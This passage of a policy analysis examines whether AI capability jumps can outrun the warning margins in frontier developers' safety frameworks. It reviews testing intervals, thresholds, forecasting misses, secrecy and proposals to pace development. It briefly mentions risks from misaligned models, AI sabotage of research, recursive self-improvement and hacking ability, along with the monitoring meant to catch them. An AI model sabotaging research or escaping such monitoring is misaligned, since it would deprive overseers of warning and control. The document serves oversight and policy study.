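An analyst can learn more from the sizes of all the jumps than from only checking whether any was very large. With 50 jumps, the standard error of the Hill estimator is about 0.2 if α = 1.5 and 0.4 if α = 3, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. But this works only if small jumps follow the same curve as large ones.

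### The long peace

Researchers who study war have debated a similar problem for years. No war since 1945 has killed as many people as either world war, and some scholars see this "long peace" as evidence that large wars have become less likely. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) asked whether the long peace could be luck.

Clauset studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. A power law fitted the 51 largest well. In the convention used here, its tail exponent was 0.53, so the mean is infinite. Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

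To test whether this slowdown was surprising, Clauset kept the dates of the wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the whole record, so the risk of a large war stayed constant. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Clauset estimated that the long peace would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

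Other statisticians have found signs of a real change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for dates at which the whole distribution of war sizes shifted, without choosing candidate dates in advance. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and 1994. According to *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), Cunen, Hjort and Nygård also put the most likely date of a change at 1950, the start of the Korean War. These results don't directly contradict Clauset's, because a method that uses the size of every war can detect a shift that a count of large wars misses. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but argues that the change can't have been dramatic.

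The dispute suggests that it may be hard to estimate the risk of a large jump from AI's recent record. War sizes have a much heavier tail than jumps in AI capability probably do on a logarithmic scale, so a period without large jumps should be somewhat more informative than a period without large wars. AI records also arrive faster than wars, and at six a year it would take 16 years to collect as many as the 95 wars. But AI research changes so quickly that jumps from 16 years ago may be a poor guide to the next one.

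Detecting such a change from the records would be difficult. Before analysing the wars, Fagan and colleagues tested their methods on artificial data in which the tail exponent rose from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through a series of 600 values. Most combinations of methods failed even to detect exactly one change. At six records a year, the AI frontier would take a century to produce 600 values. Researchers could collect that many sooner by pooling records from many benchmarks, but those records are far from independent.

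## How safety policies allow for jumps

Developers can allow for jumps by leaving a margin, or warning band, below each capability threshold and testing often enough that no model should cross the whole margin between two tests. Longer intervals between tests require a wider margin.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set both a testing interval and a safety margin. It measured them in *effective computation*, which counts better methods as well as more computing, so tripling each makes a ninefold increase. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase and set a warning threshold at a sixth of the effective computation at which it expected danger. A model just below the threshold at one test would then reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next. If effective computation grows ninefold a year, as in an example in Anthropic's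 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, or five if progress is twice as fast.

The calculation assumes that ability grows smoothly with effective computation and that testers know how much effective computation the dangerous ability requires. In a first-year review on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It could not predict the margin confidently with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

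### The policies in force in 2026

The current policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rely more on judgement than on fixed numbers.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier alarm | No fixed level | Alert thresholds below critical levels, plus lower "tracked" levels for some risks | "High" level below "Critical" |
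| When to assess | Risk report every 3–6 months, plus extra analysis of much stronger models | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after important gains | Before external release of a frontier model, among other cases |
| Rule in the first version | Every fourfold increase in effective computation, or three months | Every sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning | Every increase of more than twofold |

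Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how wide a margin should be. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter limit led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing.

Anthropic made a bigger change to its policy in February 2026. It had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

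One remaining commitment depends on how large a jump is. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A very large jump could put one company in that position, but the commitment would not apply if competitors advanced in small steps and stayed close together.

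At 28.8 points a year, Anthropic's lower estimate of the recent pace of progress, models would gain 7 to 14 points between risk reports, so they could cross most or all of a 12.5-point warning band. Anthropic therefore publishes extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions) or automated research. That determination may come some time after staff begin using the model.

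Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closest to a warning band. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), they should flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold. It may also move a threshold that a model has already reached if it judges the model is still far from the critical level. Such a move may just correct a badly placed threshold, but repeated moves could use up the margin between the alert and the critical level without anyone deciding to give it up.

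Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which apply when a risk is significant but not yet severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as automated AI research and misalignment. Hacking has only a critical level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the number of capability levels to two, High and Critical, and the range between them can serve as the warning band. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at Critical could open unprecedented ones. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to models at Critical.

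### The assumption that general ability will not leap

Google DeepMind's strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow fairly gradually. This assumption does not limit the speed of progress, so a model could still pass through a warning band in weeks. DeepMind considers it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway acceleration that leaves very little time to react.

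If progress is continuous, as DeepMind assumes, the company can test its safety methods on each new generation of models and correct them as problems appear. It can also plan for the abilities that might arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. DeepMind also considers a complete failure of this assumption, in which a single step leads from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. It thinks researchers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem, because they would have had no intermediate models on which to find it.

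Because gains on single tasks can be sudden, the assumption is safer for general ability than for the specific abilities that most thresholds describe, such as designing weapons or breaking into computers. Inputs can also grow suddenly, for instance when a developer introduces a much larger class of model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models.

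### How developers and forecasters lost warning time

#### Jumps

Claude Mythos Preview showed a jump in hacking ability, which Anthropic's safety policy did not cover. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Hacking was the main reason Anthropic restricted access to the model, but according to the model's *System Card* (2026), that decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. A wider margin below the existing thresholds would not have helped. Anthropic noticed the danger because it tested for hacking anyway.

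OpenAI had a relevant threshold when a similar case arose in August 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

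OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended automatic monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI already had reason to prepare because of the High level, but it was still introducing some of the stricter controls after the alarm. The announcement included no scores, so outsiders could not tell whether Astra's capabilities had jumped or followed a trend that OpenAI could have extrapolated.

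In both cases the developer found the ability before general release. Google also held back Gemini 4 Argon, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tests before release can therefore protect the public from misuse even when a jump leaves no earlier warning. They offer less protection against dangers inside the company, where staff may already be using the model.

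#### Misjudged trends

People can also lose warning time when every step is small, if they underestimate how quickly the steps come. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March 5, the estimate for the best model had risen from about five hours to about twelve, and Cotra considered the January forecast much too low and expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

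Starting from five hours, the first forecast implied 2.3 doublings in the year, and the revised forecast implied at least 4.3. Someone who had set a warning threshold at five hours for a danger that begins at 24 hours would have had about half the warning time they expected, even if no single model had made a large jump.

Many other forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, made some of the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

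Forecasters can tell a jump from a misjudged trend by updating to the new level and checking whether their later forecasts are still too low. But that check requires several more models, and the warning time may run out before they are released.

Anthropic has nevertheless based one alarm partly on a forecast. Its threshold for automated research is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, 2026, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. An alarm like this can go off before any model enters the warning band, so it can warn of a jump that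 would skip the band. But the forecasting record suggests that such alarms will tend to come late.

#### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Testers can miss a model in the warning band if their test cannot measure its capability precisely. METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a government had set an alarm at 10 hours and a danger threshold at 40, the model could have been below the alarm, in the warning band between the two, or past the danger threshold. The range spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months.

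METR had again run short of difficult tasks. Most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. An outside critique, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR's best-known chart made the resulting uncertainty hard to see. METR also warns that it skips some releases and may not measure others until some time after release.

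Longer tasks may not fully solve the problem. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a project of several months into pieces of a few weeks. If AI managers could do the same, systems that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, but thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. The range of projects that AI could complete would then jump while its measured time horizon rose smoothly. To have warning of this, testers would have to set their warning threshold well below 80 hours.

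#### Secrecy

A developer may know about a jump weeks before anyone else. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. It had noticed during training that the model was likely to be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use.

Anthropic used those six weeks to run tests and choose partners to help secure software. Governments and rival developers that relied on public announcements had six weeks less warning. No margin on a public benchmark would have given them that time, but a duty to report unusual internal results might have.

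### Proposals to slow down or limit the steps

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies proposed limits on AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself in a loop), and pacing the frontier. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

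A wait gives people time to study a model after a jump, though it doesn't make jumps smaller. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview from its first internal use, the model could not have helped build its successor until some time between April 25 and May 25. The wait would do little against a danger that the model itself posed, such as hacking, unless the developer also restricted other uses. The rule would also depend on someone deciding which models count as "much stronger", which is hard when tests run out of difficult tasks.

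OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting the size of steps more directly (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity* as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words, so a lower number is better.

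Perplexity has the advantage of improving fairly predictably as developers add computation, but a single skill can appear abruptly while text prediction improves smoothly. A developer could therefore keep every step in perplexity small and still produce a jump in a dangerous skill.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised other objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), but also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make models more capable without improving their prediction of ordinary text, so the largest steps under a perplexity limit might come from the training that the limit measures worst.

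Some critics object to the companies' role in writing the rules. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to protect themselves. The cost of assessments would fall hardest on small developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. But a rule that favours large companies can still provide more warning time, so the objection is mostly about how to design the law.

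Others think that companies like Anthropic ask too little of themselves. A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. This criticism is relevant to warning time because a company can abandon a voluntary limit just when it starts to matter. Amodei says a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

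Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company on its own initiative, and in late November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause gives safeguards time to catch up. But if development continues during the pause, several small internal advances could reach the public as one large jump, unless Anthropic publishes test results in the meantime.

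### Which response suits which tail

The next table inverts the earlier formulas to show how wide a band would need to be to keep the chance of no warning at 5% or 1%.

| Distribution of jump sizes | Band for a 5% chance | Band for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 3 | 1.7 mean jumps | 3.8 mean jumps |
| Exponential | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 5 | 25 |
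| Power law, α = 1.5 | 59 | about 1,500 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | about 97 | about 400 |

If the average jump is 2.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lognormal with σ = 1, the closest match to AI benchmarks, implies that limiting the chance of no warning to 5% requires a band of 12 points, and limiting it to 1% requires about 25. The 25-point band is wider than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With the two heaviest tails, even a 5% chance would require a band that models take ten years or more to cross, at six records a year, which is too long for the warning to indicate when to act.

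Testing more often helps most when the tail is thin, because the danger then comes mainly from many small gains adding up between tests. It doesn't help when a large jump arrives in one finished model. Testing partly trained versions can sometimes catch such a jump early, since a model that ends up far above its predecessor may pass through the warning band during training. Google's framework provides for tests at various stages of development. Testing during training works less well if the gain comes from a new tool or method that the developer adds at the end.

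Smaller steps in ability would work however heavy the tail is, provided that none was larger than the warning band. But developers control inputs, such as computation, more directly than abilities. They could limit each increase in effective computation and test in between if an ability grows smoothly, but even a small increase could produce the whole jump in a skill that models either have or lack.

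If jumps are very heavy-tailed, the best protection is safeguards that developers prepare before any alarm, because these don't depend on a model landing in the capability band that triggers the alarm. OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

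Early safeguards cost money and may restrict legitimate uses for years before any model is dangerous. They also work only against dangers that someone has foreseen. Google says that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards models beyond the current frontier will need, and that it may choose them only when a model reaches the relevant level. After a very large jump, it would have to choose safeguards for a model already past that level.
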